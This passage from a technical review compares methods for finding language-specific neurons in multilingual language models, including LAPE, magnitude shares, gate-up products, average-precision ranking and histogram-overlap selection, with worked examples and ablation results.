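The sets for different languages hardly overlap. For any two sets, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one was no more than 0.0029, compared with an expected value of about 0.010 for two random sets of this size. But the low overlap is largely a result of the ranking method, since a neuron with a high share in one domain must have low shares in the others. The sets for academic subjects also barely overlapped, with most pairs at 0.0015 or less, although none of their neurons had a strong preference. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence that the languages use separate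 mechanisms.

This measure also depends on which languages are compared. As with LAPE, adding a close relative such as Portuguese would probably make many Spanish neurons look less specific to Spanish.

The English text also came from a different source, Wikipedia articles, while the Spanish and Chinese text came from a collection of translations. A neuron that responds to encyclopedic style could therefore get a high English share for a reason unrelated to English. Using texts with the same content in each language would reduce this problem, at least for the three human languages.

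Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers of all three models, while English and code neurons were spread more evenly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions removed the peak in the early layers that Tang and colleagues saw in LLaMA-2. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, because the two studies used different model families with different training.

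### Scoring a neuron by what changes without it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, describe their method in terms of removal. A neuron's importance for a text is the length of the change in a layer's output when the neuron's weights are zero:

importance = ‖layer output without the neuron − layer output with it‖

They define a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in the attention step. For a feed-forward neuron, the definition turns out to be a measure of magnitude. The layer's output is a sum over neurons, so taking one away removes exactly its own term, z·w_out. On a single token, the length of the change is |z|·‖w_out‖. For a text of T tokens, it is

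importance = ‖w_out‖ · √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_T²)

This holds exactly when the layer adds its feed-forward output directly to the residual stream. It also explains how Zhao and colleagues can score all the neurons in a layer in parallel, without running the model again for each one. They measure the change at the output of the same layer, before later layers can amplify or cancel it. So although the score is described in terms of removing a neuron, it doesn't test whether the model needs that neuron to predict the text.

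The formula differs from average |z| in three ways. First, it includes the length of the output vector, which matters because the method compares different neurons with one threshold. Second, it gives more weight to rare large values. For example, a neuron with |z| = 1 on each of 100 tokens and a neuron with |z| = 10 on one token and 0 on the other 99 have the same root of summed squares, 10, but their average |z| is 1 and 0.1 respectively. Third, the score grows with the length of the text. If the typical size of z stays the same, a text four times as long doubles the score.

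A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance reaches the threshold in every document of that language. This favours neurons that respond consistently over those that react to one topic. But like the fixed cut-off on activation probability, the rule doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that contributes heavily in every language can count as specific to all of them.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that English has many neurons, based on the limited overlap between English neurons and those of other languages, whereas LAPE finds very few. This may be because entropy penalizes an English neuron for also being active in other languages, while a separate threshold for each language does not.

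They also checked whether the neurons common to all languages were general-purpose. In Mistral, switching off most of the selected neurons lowered accuracy on maths problems in languages other than English by an average of 8.0 percentage points. When they left the common neurons on, accuracy still fell by 7.6 points, so those neurons did not cause most of the drop. They made up only 0.02% of the model's neurons.

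Later results suggest that common neurons make up a larger part of the selection in other models. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of criterion to 20 models and six languages, and separated the neurons selected for all six languages from the rest of each language's selection. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of the model, so about half of the neurons selected for a typical language were common to all six. The ratio of common to remaining neurons rose from one model generation to the next.

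Chen and colleagues' formula for "language-exclusive" neurons removes only the neurons common to all six languages, so a neuron selected for five of them would still count as exclusive to each of the five. A threshold on magnitude must be combined with a comparison across languages, such as the language share, to find neurons that favour one language.

### Why the 2024 baseline did not test absolute size

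When Tang and colleagues introduced LAPE, they also tested language activation value entropy (LAVE), which resembles the magnitude criterion. LAVE follows the same steps as LAPE but uses a neuron's mean activation value in each language instead of its activation probability. When they set 1% of the neurons in LLaMA-2 7B to zero, LAVE's selection caused more interference between languages than LAPE's. For example, switching off the Indonesian neurons that LAVE selected also made the model worse at predicting Spanish. LAVE still did better than their other alternatives, which showed no clear language pattern.

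A comparison with LAVE does not establish that frequency identifies language neurons better than size does, because LAVE, as described, averages signed values, so positive and negative values cancel. For example, suppose a neuron's gate activation is −0.2 on three-quarters of French tokens, 0.6 on the remaining quarter, and always 0.05 in Spanish. Its signed mean in French is −0.15 + 0.15 = 0, which is lower than in Spanish, although its mean absolute activation in French is 0.30, six times as large as in Spanish.

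Negative means can also make the entropy in the next step impossible to calculate. Suppose a neuron's means in three languages are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. Dividing by their sum gives 3, −1 and −1, which are not valid shares, and the entropy formula uses logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers. Tang and colleagues don't specify how they handled such cases. Taking absolute values after averaging would make the calculation possible, but positive and negative activations would already have cancelled in the means.

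If LAVE, like LAPE, used the gate activation, it also differs from the magnitude criterion by leaving out the up value. A neuron can then have a large mean in a language where its up value is close to zero and it contributes little. LAVE's interference could come from the cancellation, from the missing up value, or from using average size at all, and the experiment can't separate these. To test the magnitude criterion, Tang and colleagues would have had to select the same number of neurons in the same model by the mean of |z|.

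## When do the two criteria pick different neurons?

This table uses five invented neurons in a model with two languages, French and Chinese, to show where the criteria disagree. Both criteria here use the gate activation a, so they differ only in that one counts positive values and the other averages absolute values. When a neuron is active on only some tokens, its value on the others is close to zero.

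| Neuron | French | Chinese | Activation probability (French, Chinese) | French language share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger in French | always positive, average 2.0 | always positive, average 0.2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Opposite signs | always 0.25 | always −0.25 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Never positive | always −0.25 | always −0.02 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Rare or frequent | 4.0 on 5% of tokens | 0.25 on 80% of tokens | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.50 |
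| Rare but very strong | 8.0 on 5% of tokens | 0.25 on 80% of tokens | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.67 |

The sign criterion misses the neuron whose activation is larger in French, because that activation is always positive in both languages, but the magnitude criterion finds it. The neuron with opposite signs in the two languages has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, so the sign criterion finds it. The magnitude criterion misses it because its absolute value is the same in both languages.

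With SiLU, the magnitude criterion can miss a neuron with opposite signs in two languages only if its activations are small. SiLU never falls below about −0.278, so a neuron that is always negative in Chinese has a mean absolute activation of at most 0.278 in that language. If its mean absolute activation in French is 1.0, French accounts for at least 1/1.278, or 0.78, of the two languages' total, and both criteria select the neuron.

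The neuron that is never positive has no LAPE score, because its activation probabilities add up to zero and LAPE divides by that sum. A gate input near −1.9 in French and near −5.6 in Chinese would produce its activation values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows four real neurons that are negative in all seven languages and four that are positive in all seven. Each has one language clearly apart from the rest, and LAPE missed all eight. The magnitude criterion would assign such a neuron to the language that stands apart only if the neuron's activations are larger in that language than in the others.

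In the last two rows, the criteria disagree because the neuron activates rarely but strongly on French and often but weakly on Chinese. Values of 4.0 on 5% of French tokens and 0.25 on 80% of Chinese tokens both average 0.20, so the language share is equal for the two languages, while the sign criterion assigns the neuron to Chinese. If the French values double to 8.0, the size criterion assigns the neuron to French and the sign criterion still assigns it to Chinese.

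SiLU's small negative values can also make a neuron's language preference harder to detect with the magnitude criterion. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on 60% of French tokens and 6% of Chinese tokens, and −0.15 on all the others. The activation is positive ten times as often in French, but its mean absolute value is 0.36 in French and 0.17 in Chinese, a French share of only 0.68. With ReLU, the negative values would be zeros and the share would be 0.91.

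### What the up branch changes

Using the gate-up product z instead of the gate activation a can change whether the two criteria pick the same neurons. Suppose a neuron has a gate activation of −0.278 and an up value of 5 on a typical Chinese token, and a gate activation of 0.05 and an up value of 0.2 on a typical French token. Its z is then −1.39 in Chinese and 0.01 in French. The sign criterion, applied to a, counts the neuron as active only in French, although its contribution is 139 times as large in magnitude in Chinese. Its Chinese language share is 0.85 based on a and 0.99 based on z.

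The up branch can also shrink a large gate activation, which is why Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, use z, although they note that most earlier studies used a. They were looking for neurons that move a sentence's internal representation towards the region typical of one language, or towards a region that languages share. They scored each neuron in three steps:

1. Take the residual stream just before the feed-forward step, at the last token of a sentence.
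2. Add only this neuron's contribution, z·w_out.
3. Measure how much closer this brings the representation to the average for the target region, and average the result over 1,000 sentences.

Their reason for using z is convincing when the aim is to measure contributions, but it doesn't show that z is also better for telling languages apart. They didn't repeat the search with a to test this.

### The sign and scale of z are partly arbitrary

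The drawback of z is that a model can have different values of z and still behave in exactly the same way. Take any number s other than zero, multiply a neuron's up weights by s, divide its output vector by s, and leave the gate weights alone. Then

new up value = x·(s·w_up) = s·u

new z = a·(s·u) = s·z

new contribution = (s·z)·(w_out/s) = z·w_out

The contribution is the same for every input. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this rule for a whole layer, with a separate s for each neuron. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the rule for positive s and adds that the rescaling also changes the gradients of the weights, so a score based on gradients doesn't automatically avoid the problem.

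With s = −1, this is the sign reversal that Gerstner and Schütze pointed out. It can greatly change a LAPE score based on z. In the earlier example, z was above zero on 90% of French tokens and 10% of all others. With six other languages, the entropy is 1.39, equivalent to an even spread over four languages. The reversal raises it to 1.85, equivalent to an even spread over more than six. If the example has only two languages, the entropy stays the same but the neuron's label switches from one language to the other.

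Neither change is possible for the gate activation in a SwiGLU layer, because scaling or reversing the gate weights changes what the neuron computes. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that SiLU does not scale in proportion to its input. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.73 to 1.76, and no fixed change to the other weights can undo this for every input.

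In a plain ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number. Dividing the neuron's output vector by that number then leaves the model's output unchanged. The size of a ReLU activation is therefore arbitrary, but this rescaling never changes its sign.

| Number | Sign | Size | Language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in a plain ReLU layer | fixed | arbitrary | fixed |
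| Gate activation a in a SwiGLU layer | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Gate-up product z in a SwiGLU layer | arbitrary | arbitrary | fixed |

Counting positive values was thus a sound choice for ReLU networks. It remains sound for a, but not for z.

The magnitude criterion cannot rank neurons against each other by raw |z|, because the scaling changes |z| without changing the model's behavior. Suppose one neuron's mean |z| is 0.50 in French and 0.10 in Chinese, and another's is 0.20 and 0.15. The first ranks higher for French, but scaling it by s = 0.1 lowers its means to 0.05 and 0.01, so it then ranks lower. Each neuron's French share, which is its French mean divided by the sum of its two means, stays at 0.83 for the first and 0.57 for the second because s cancels. Multiplying |z| by the length of the neuron's output vector also removes the effect of s, because that length changes by the opposite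 factor.

The scaling doesn't affect the ranking by language share that Armstrong and colleagues use, but it can affect which neurons they exclude for having the largest mean |z|. The effect in trained models is probably modest because weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, discourages extreme values of s. For a given contribution, the penalty is lowest when the up weights and the output vector have the same length.

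Ignoring an arbitrary sign can make a large difference. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) studies a related symmetry in models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, where any coordinate of the residual stream can change sign if the surrounding weights change with it. Sweeney shuffled the coordinates of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, reversed some of their signs, and then tried to match them with the originals. Matching by signed correlation recovered just under half of the coordinates, while matching by absolute correlation recovered all of them. The experiment is not about language neurons, since this symmetry leaves a and z unchanged, but it supports using absolute values when the sign is arbitrary.

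### How LAPE performs on a and on z

On average, a is above zero on about a quarter of tokens and z on about half. In Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, the rate for a ranges from 16% to 48% across layers, while the rate for z is within about 0.1 percentage points of 50% in every layer.

The paper then tests LAPE with neurons selected from a and with neurons selected from z. In both cases it mean-patches the selected neurons' gate activations. The table shows LAPE's mean selectivity, which is the damage to the target language divided by the damage to the other languages.

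| Model and test text | Selected from a | Selected from z |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wikipedia | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FLORES | 40.5 | 5.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Wikipedia | 28.2 | 7.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B, FLORES | 43.3 | 9.8 |

FLORES is a collection of sentences translated into many languages. Zhang and colleagues' variant of LAPE fell even more, from 126.0 to 13.3, on Llama-3.1-8B and Wikipedia text.

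A simple calculation shows how multiplying by the up value can remove the information that LAPE relies on. Let p be the probability that the gate activation is positive and q the probability that the up value is positive, and suppose the two signs are independent. The product is positive when both signs agree, so

P(z > 0) = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, z is positive on half of the tokens whatever p is. A neuron whose gate activation is positive on 90% of French and 10% of Chinese tokens then has a positive z on half of the tokens in both languages. If the sizes of a and u are also independent, the mean of |z| is the mean of |a| times the mean of |u|, so the language share is the same for z as for a as long as the mean of |u| is the same in both languages. Real gate and up values are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows why moving from a to z should weaken the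 sign criterion more than the magnitude criterion.

The paper also argues that z is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign carries no information about language. The 50% average doesn't establish this for individual neurons. If half of the neurons were positive on 90% of tokens and the other half on 10%, the average would also be 50%. The sign reversal makes an average near 50% likely anyway, because nothing in training favours a neuron over its mirror image.

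The small variation between layers is better evidence. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. If each neuron were positive on either 90% or 10% of tokens, chosen at random with equal probability, the layer averages would typically differ from 50% by about 0.3 percentage points. The measured differences are much smaller, which suggests that most neurons are positive about half the time across all the languages combined. But a small minority could still be exceptions, and these could include the 1% of neurons that LAPE selects.

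Results from Tezuka and Inoue suggest that such a minority exists. For the ten neurons that moved LLaMA3-8B's representations most strongly towards the Korean region, whether a sentence was Korean explained an average of 76% of the variance in z. The average could not be that high if all ten were positive half the time both in Korean and in the other languages. LAPE's selectivity of 4.5 also suggests that the sign of z carries some information, since a set of neurons that damaged all languages equally would score 1.

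Some of LAPE's loss probably comes from the arbitrary sign. LAPE tends to select a neuron whose z is mostly positive in French and mostly negative elsewhere, but not the same neuron with its sign reversed, even though both have the same effect in the model. A rule based on the gap between two languages' positive rates would score both the same, because reversing the sign turns every rate p into 1 − p and leaves the size of the gap unchanged. The paper doesn't test such a rule. Its own selection method compares the full distributions of activations, so neither sign nor scale affects it. That method's selectivity fell much less than LAPE's, from 273.7 to 193.9 on Llama-3.1-8B with Wikipedia text.

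On this evidence, the sign criterion should use a. The argument for using z with the magnitude criterion is that z scales the contribution, and the language share removes z's arbitrary sign and scale. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than measurement, because the selectivity measurements cover only LAPE, its variant and the distribution-based method.

### No direct comparison yet

No published study seems to have compared LAPE with mean |z| on the same model, using equal numbers of neurons. We therefore don't know how many neurons in a real model resemble the invented cases above, or which criterion picks the more important neurons.

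Armstrong and colleagues describe their effects as substantially larger than those of Tang and colleagues, but they did not run LAPE, and the difference may have little to do with the criterion. They switched off 2% of all neurons for each domain, or about 9,200 in Mistral-7B. LAPE assigns an average of 655 neurons to each of seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same total number of feed-forward neurons. Armstrong and colleagues also compare increases in negative log-likelihood with changes in perplexity, which are on a different scale.

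One check in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* is closer to a test of size, because it ranks neurons by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are in the units of the activation. For a neuron whose activations are shifted upwards in French without any other change, this distance equals the difference between the two averages. Mean-patching 2,972 neurons selected this way in Llama-3.1-8B raised the negative log-likelihood in the target language by 0.62 nats, compared with 1.20 nats for the same number selected by the paper's main measure, which doesn't depend on units. Selectivity was also lower with the Wasserstein-1 distance, at 117 compared with 198.

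According to the paper, this happens because the distance ranks the neurons with the largest variance first. This is a good reason not to rank neurons by raw differences in size. It is weaker evidence against the language share, because the share divides out each neuron's overall size and because the check used a instead of z.

The choice of method affects which neurons are selected, even when the activations are the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE and the paper's main method both used the activations *a*, but only 989 of LAPE's 4,587 neurons were also among the 2,972 single-language neurons that the main method selected.

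A fair test would apply both criteria, counting positive values and averaging absolute values, to both a and z in the same model. All four resulting selections would have to be compared with the same text, number of neurons per language and replacement values. If the up values behave roughly as in the calculation above, counting positive values of z should do worst.

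## What do negative values and whole distributions reveal?

A neuron's activations can distinguish one language from others even if they never rise above zero and are not largest in that language. To find such neurons, some researchers measure how clearly a neuron's values in one language separate from its values in the others.

### Sorting texts by a neuron's value

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated every neuron as a simple language detector. They ran 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) through models from the XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 families, all from 2023 or earlier. To find French neurons, for example, the procedure is:

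1. For each neuron and text, average the neuron's values over the tokens, keeping their signs.
2. Sort all 3,000 texts by this average, highest first.
3. Compute the average precision. At each French text, take the share of French texts among all the texts down to that point, then average these shares.
4. Rank the neurons by this score, and keep the 1,000 highest and the 1,000 lowest.

Suppose two of six texts are French. If a neuron ranks the French texts first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. If it ranks them last, the shares are 1/5 and 2/6, and the average precision is 0.27. With 500 French texts among 3,000, the average precision is 1 for a neuron that ranks all the French texts first, about 0.17 for a neuron unrelated to French, and about 0.09 for one that ranks them all last.

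The neurons at the bottom of the ranking separate French from the other languages as sharply as those at the top. Kojima and colleagues adapted a method that other researchers had designed for concepts such as word senses, and that original method kept only the top neurons. Keeping both ends also prevents an arbitrary sign from affecting the selection, because a neuron whose values change sign just moves to the other end of the ranking.

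Kojima and colleagues describe the bottom neurons as correlated with negative activation values, but a neuron can rank there by having lower activations on the target language than on other texts. A neuron that averages 0.2 on French texts and 2.0 on all others also ends up at the bottom for French.

Researchers tested whether the neurons at the bottom of the ranking matter by fixing neurons at their median values for a target language and having the model generate text without a prompt. In the BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, 6% of the texts were in Chinese before this change. Fixing the bottom Chinese neurons raised the share to 89%, while fixing the top ones lowered it to 1%. A method that discarded the bottom neurons would therefore have missed this increase. In the smallest XGLM model, the top neurons were more effective on average.

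The score can miss two kinds of neuron. It uses one average per text, so it can't detect a neuron whose value is 2 on half of the French tokens, −2 on the other half, and near zero in other languages. It also compares one language with all the others together. If a neuron responds equally to Chinese and Japanese, texts in both languages mix at the top of the list, so the neuron scores only about 0.5 for either language and ranks below neurons that favour one of them.

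The neurons that this method selected lay mostly in the first and last few layers, and not all of them were feed-forward neurons. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 neurons in Llama-2-7B, which has only about 352,000 feed-forward neurons. Their total equals the number of outputs from all seven weight matrices in each layer, added up across all layers, and four of those matrices belong to the attention step. They also state in their abstract that languages overlap by less than 5%. This holds for the smallest XGLM model, but in the smallest BLOOM model French and Spanish shared 168 of their 2,000 neurons, or 8.4%, compared with about 18 for two random sets of that size.

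### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids both blind spots by comparing every pair of languages over the full range of gate activations. The method has five steps:

1. Record each neuron's gate activation on 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages, the same seven that Tang and colleagues used for LAPE.
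2. Make a histogram for each language. The bins cover three standard deviations on either side of the neuron's overall mean.
3. For each pair of languages, add up the smaller of the two shares in every bin. This is the overlap coefficient, which is 0 if the histograms have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.
4. Consider every way of dividing the languages into two groups. Choose the division for which the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible.
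5. Keep the neuron if this largest overlap is at or below a threshold, and assign the neuron to the smaller group.

The threshold is the 1st percentile of the overlap coefficients over all neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.40, and 3,626 of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons met it. Of these, 2,972 belonged to one language and 654 to a group of languages.

Here is an invented neuron with three languages and four wide bins (the real histograms have 400). Each number is the share of a language's tokens in that bin.

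| Language | Below −0.2 | −0.2 to −0.1 | −0.1 to 0 | Above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

For English and French, the smaller shares are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, so the overlap is 0.30. The same sum gives 0.35 for English and Spanish, and 0.95 for French and Spanish. If English is separated from French and Spanish, the largest overlap between the groups is 0.35. Either of the other two divisions separates French from Spanish, so its largest overlap is 0.95. The method therefore chooses the first division, and it labels the neuron English because 0.35 is below 0.40. LAPE would not distinguish the languages, because the activation is above zero on 5% of tokens in each.

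The magnitude criterion would probably detect this neuron, since its absolute values are largest in English. But if English had the French row of the table, and French and Spanish both had the English row, English would still stand apart, with an overlap of 0.30. The new method would still label the neuron English, even though English would now rank last by average size.

An overlap limit of 0.40 is fairly demanding. With two equally common languages at that limit, the best way of guessing a token's language from the neuron's activation alone would be right 80% of the time (one minus half the overlap). For a selected neuron, the accuracy is at least this high for every pair made up of one language from each group.

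The method's details seem to matter little. Histograms with 50 to 800 bins selected almost the same neurons, as did other measures of how much two distributions overlap. Dividing the languages into only two groups also lost little, since only 50 of the selected neurons had a second division clear enough to pass the threshold. *CRANE* (2026) also compares the shapes of distributions across languages, but it uses neurons' relevance scores instead of their activations.

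The overlap coefficient ignores how far apart two distributions are. Two histograms that don't overlap score 0 whether the gap between them is 0.01 or 3. With SiLU, gate inputs near −6 and −8 give activations of about −0.015 and −0.003. A neuron with the first activation in English and the second in French would separate the two languages perfectly but add almost nothing to the residual stream unless its up value were very large. The method sets no minimum activation size, so evidence that the selected neurons matter has to come from interventions.

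### Four patterns, and how common they are

The paper sorts the single-language neurons into four patterns and illustrates each with four real examples.

| Pattern | Target language | Other languages | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target positive | above zero | below zero | finds the examples |
| Only the target negative | below zero | above zero | misses them |
| All positive | above zero, at a distinct level | above zero | misses them |
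| All negative | below zero, at a distinct level | below zero | misses them |

LAPE misses the last two patterns because the activation probabilities hardly differ between languages. The probabilities do differ when only the target language has negative values, but inactivity in a single language barely lowers the entropy. A neuron that is never active on English and active on 90% of tokens in six other languages scores 1.79. If the same formula used the share of tokens on which the neuron is inactive (100% in English, 10% elsewhere), the score would be 1.33, equivalent to an even spread over fewer than four languages. A second LAPE ranking based on inactivity, which the paper doesn't try, might therefore recover many of these neurons while keeping the activation threshold at zero.

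The paper gives the share of each language's neurons whose mean activation in that language is negative, but not the number of neurons that follow each pattern. For English, this share was 70% in Llama-3.1-8B, 72% in SmolLM3-3B and 63% in Qwen3-4B. For the other six languages, it was never above 9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, these percentages correspond to about 130 English neurons and only about 30 neurons for all the other languages together, roughly 5% of the single-language neurons.

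Negative means therefore explain most of what LAPE misses for English, but little of what it misses elsewhere. A more likely explanation for the other languages is that LAPE treats weak and strong positive activations alike. Consider two invented neurons:

- One is above 1 on 95% of French tokens and negative on the rest. In the six other languages it is positive on 25% of tokens, but never above 0.3. The French histogram overlaps with the others by at most 0.05. The entropy is 1.76, so LAPE has little chance of selecting it.
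- The other is positive on 55% of French tokens and 3% of tokens elsewhere, and its negative values look the same in every language. Its entropy is only 1.00, which suits LAPE. But the 45% of French tokens with negative values look like any other language, so the overlap is at least 0.45 and the new method rejects it.

The averages in Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. For languages other than English, the neurons selected by the new method had mean activations of 0.94 to 1.17 in their own language and close to zero in the others. LAPE's neurons averaged 0.45 to 0.65 in their own language.

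The English neurons, by contrast, had an average activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in the other six languages. Many of them could just as well be called non-English neurons. They are labeled English because of a rule that assigns a neuron to the smaller group, on the assumption that the language that stands apart is the one most strongly associated with the neuron.

This changes how language-specific neurons appear to be distributed among languages. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that earlier work found about equal numbers for every language except English, which had far fewer. LAPE's counts in Llama-3.1-8B partly fit this summary, with 61 neurons for English and between 442 and 1,057 for each of the other languages. With the new method, English has 188, close to Vietnamese with 199 and Japanese with 247, while French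 has 780 and Indonesian 915. Much of the English shortage therefore came from looking for neurons that are active on English.

The selected neurons are also more concentrated in the late layers, with 66% in the last five of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, compared with 49% of LAPE's. The first six layers contain only about 5% of each set, so although the paper describes both distributions as U-shaped, the early peak is very small in this model.

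### Why Chinese appears mainly together with Japanese

Chinese now has the fewest neurons of its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method assigns 27 neurons to Chinese alone and 376, or 93% of the total, to groups of languages that include Chinese. The largest group is Chinese and Japanese, with 232 neurons.

This follows from comparing languages in pairs. A neuron counts as specific to Chinese only if it behaves differently on Chinese than on each of the other six languages, including Japanese. Japanese uses many characters of Chinese origin, so a neuron that responds to them will have similar histograms in both languages. The best division then separates Chinese and Japanese from the other five languages.

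Japanese has more neurons of its own than Chinese, probably because it also uses two scripts that Chinese doesn't have. A neuron that responds to those scripts can separate Japanese from every other language in the comparison. Chinese has many characters that Japanese doesn't use, but no separate script. The paper attributes the group to shared characters but doesn't test whether the two extra scripts explain the difference between the two languages.

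Mean-patching shows that the model has neurons that matter for Chinese, but that the method assigns them to the joint group. Patching the 27 Chinese neurons raised the negative log-likelihood of Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.009 nats. Patching the 232 neurons in the joint group raised it by 1.24 nats and raised the figure for Japanese text by 0.92. This group was also the largest in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for many languages.

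Many of the 232 neurons would presumably count as Chinese if Japanese were left out of the comparison. The two languages do not overlap strongly in every model. Kojima and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese shared more neurons than other pairs in Llama-2-7B, but only 5 of 2,000 in the smallest BLOOM model, the fewest of any pair. This may be because BLOOM's training text did not officially include Japanese.

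French and Spanish also share a group of 129 neurons, but each has several hundred of its own. Indonesian and Vietnamese share only 26. The variant of LAPE that allows for shared neurons selects more for these groups (407 for Chinese and Japanese, for instance). But across the four largest groups, the damage per neuron was about seven times as high with the distribution-aware selection.

### How much damage each neuron accounts for

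The paper's main result compares how much worse the model predicts a language after mean-patching that language's neurons. The table shows the rise in negative log-likelihood, in nats, for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text.

| Language | LAPE: neurons | LAPE: rise | Distribution-aware: neurons | Distribution-aware: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 |
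| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 |

Dividing each rise by the number of neurons and averaging over the seven languages gives about 0.0040 nats per neuron for the new method and 0.0008 for LAPE. The ratio between them is 4.9, the paper's headline figure. On FLORES, the collection of translated sentences, the ratio was 5.4.

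The ratio depends on the averaging method. Dividing the total rise by the total number of neurons gives only 3.3, because the headline figure gives Vietnamese and English, which have few neurons and large effects, the same weight as Indonesian. The Spanish comparison is easier to interpret because both methods selected almost the same number of neurons. There, the new method's set did about 25 times as much damage as LAPE's. For Japanese, LAPE's larger set did more damage in total.

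Part of the advantage comes from using mean-patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and so has the most effect on neurons whose averages differ between languages. With zero-ablation, the two methods' sets of neurons did about the same total damage.

The paper also reports patching three subsets of neurons separately to see which ones cause the difference. The rises below are averages over the seven languages, again on Wikipedia text.

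| Model | Selected by | Neurons | Rise in the target language | Rise in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | new method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | both methods | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 |
| SmolLM3-3B | new method only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 |

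The neurons that only LAPE selected make up more than three-quarters of its set, yet they did the least damage to the target language and the most to the others. About a fifth of LAPE's neurons were also in the new selection, and these seem to account for much of LAPE's effect. A researcher who has only activation probabilities might therefore do better by selecting far fewer than the usual 1% of neurons, although this comparison doesn't test that directly.

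In Llama-3.1-8B, patching both parts of the new selection at the same time raised the negative log-likelihood by 1.20 nats, more than twice the sum of their separate effects (0.265 + 0.295 = 0.56 nats). One likely reason is that each part can partly compensate when only the other is patched.

Adding more neurons eventually has little further effect, though. In SmolLM3-3B, loosening the threshold from 1.5% to 5% more than tripled the number of selected neurons, but the average damage from the single-language sets rose only from 1.47 to 1.64 nats. Damage per neuron therefore depends on the whole set, including its size, so a ratio such as 4.9 is hard to interpret when the sets differ in size. When the paper compared sets of equal size, using selectivity instead of damage per neuron, the new method was still well ahead of LAPE.

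### Negative gate inputs and grammar

Kong and colleagues provide independent evidence that models use negative values, though their study is about syntax, not differences between languages. They set the negative gate inputs of selected neurons to zero and left positive ones unchanged. With SiLU, this changes the gate activation by at most 0.28 on any token.

They selected neurons whose gate inputs had an unusual distribution. For each neuron, they rescaled the gate inputs on English Wikipedia text to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution. They altered the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distance, which they call Wasserstein neurons. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an older model that uses GELU, separated function words such as "for" and "the".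 In eight of the ten pairs of tokens it separated most strongly, both values were negative.

One control altered the same number of random neurons in the same way. A second control altered enough of the neurons with the most nearly normal distributions to raise perplexity (a measure of prediction error) as much as altering the Wasserstein neurons did. In the grammar tests, matching that rise required altering 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

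Each test item is a pair of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right on average. BLiMP covers a wide range of grammar, while TSE focuses on a few constructions such as subject–verb agreement.

| Model and test | Unaltered | Wasserstein neurons | Perplexity-matched control | Random control |
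|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B, BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B, TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

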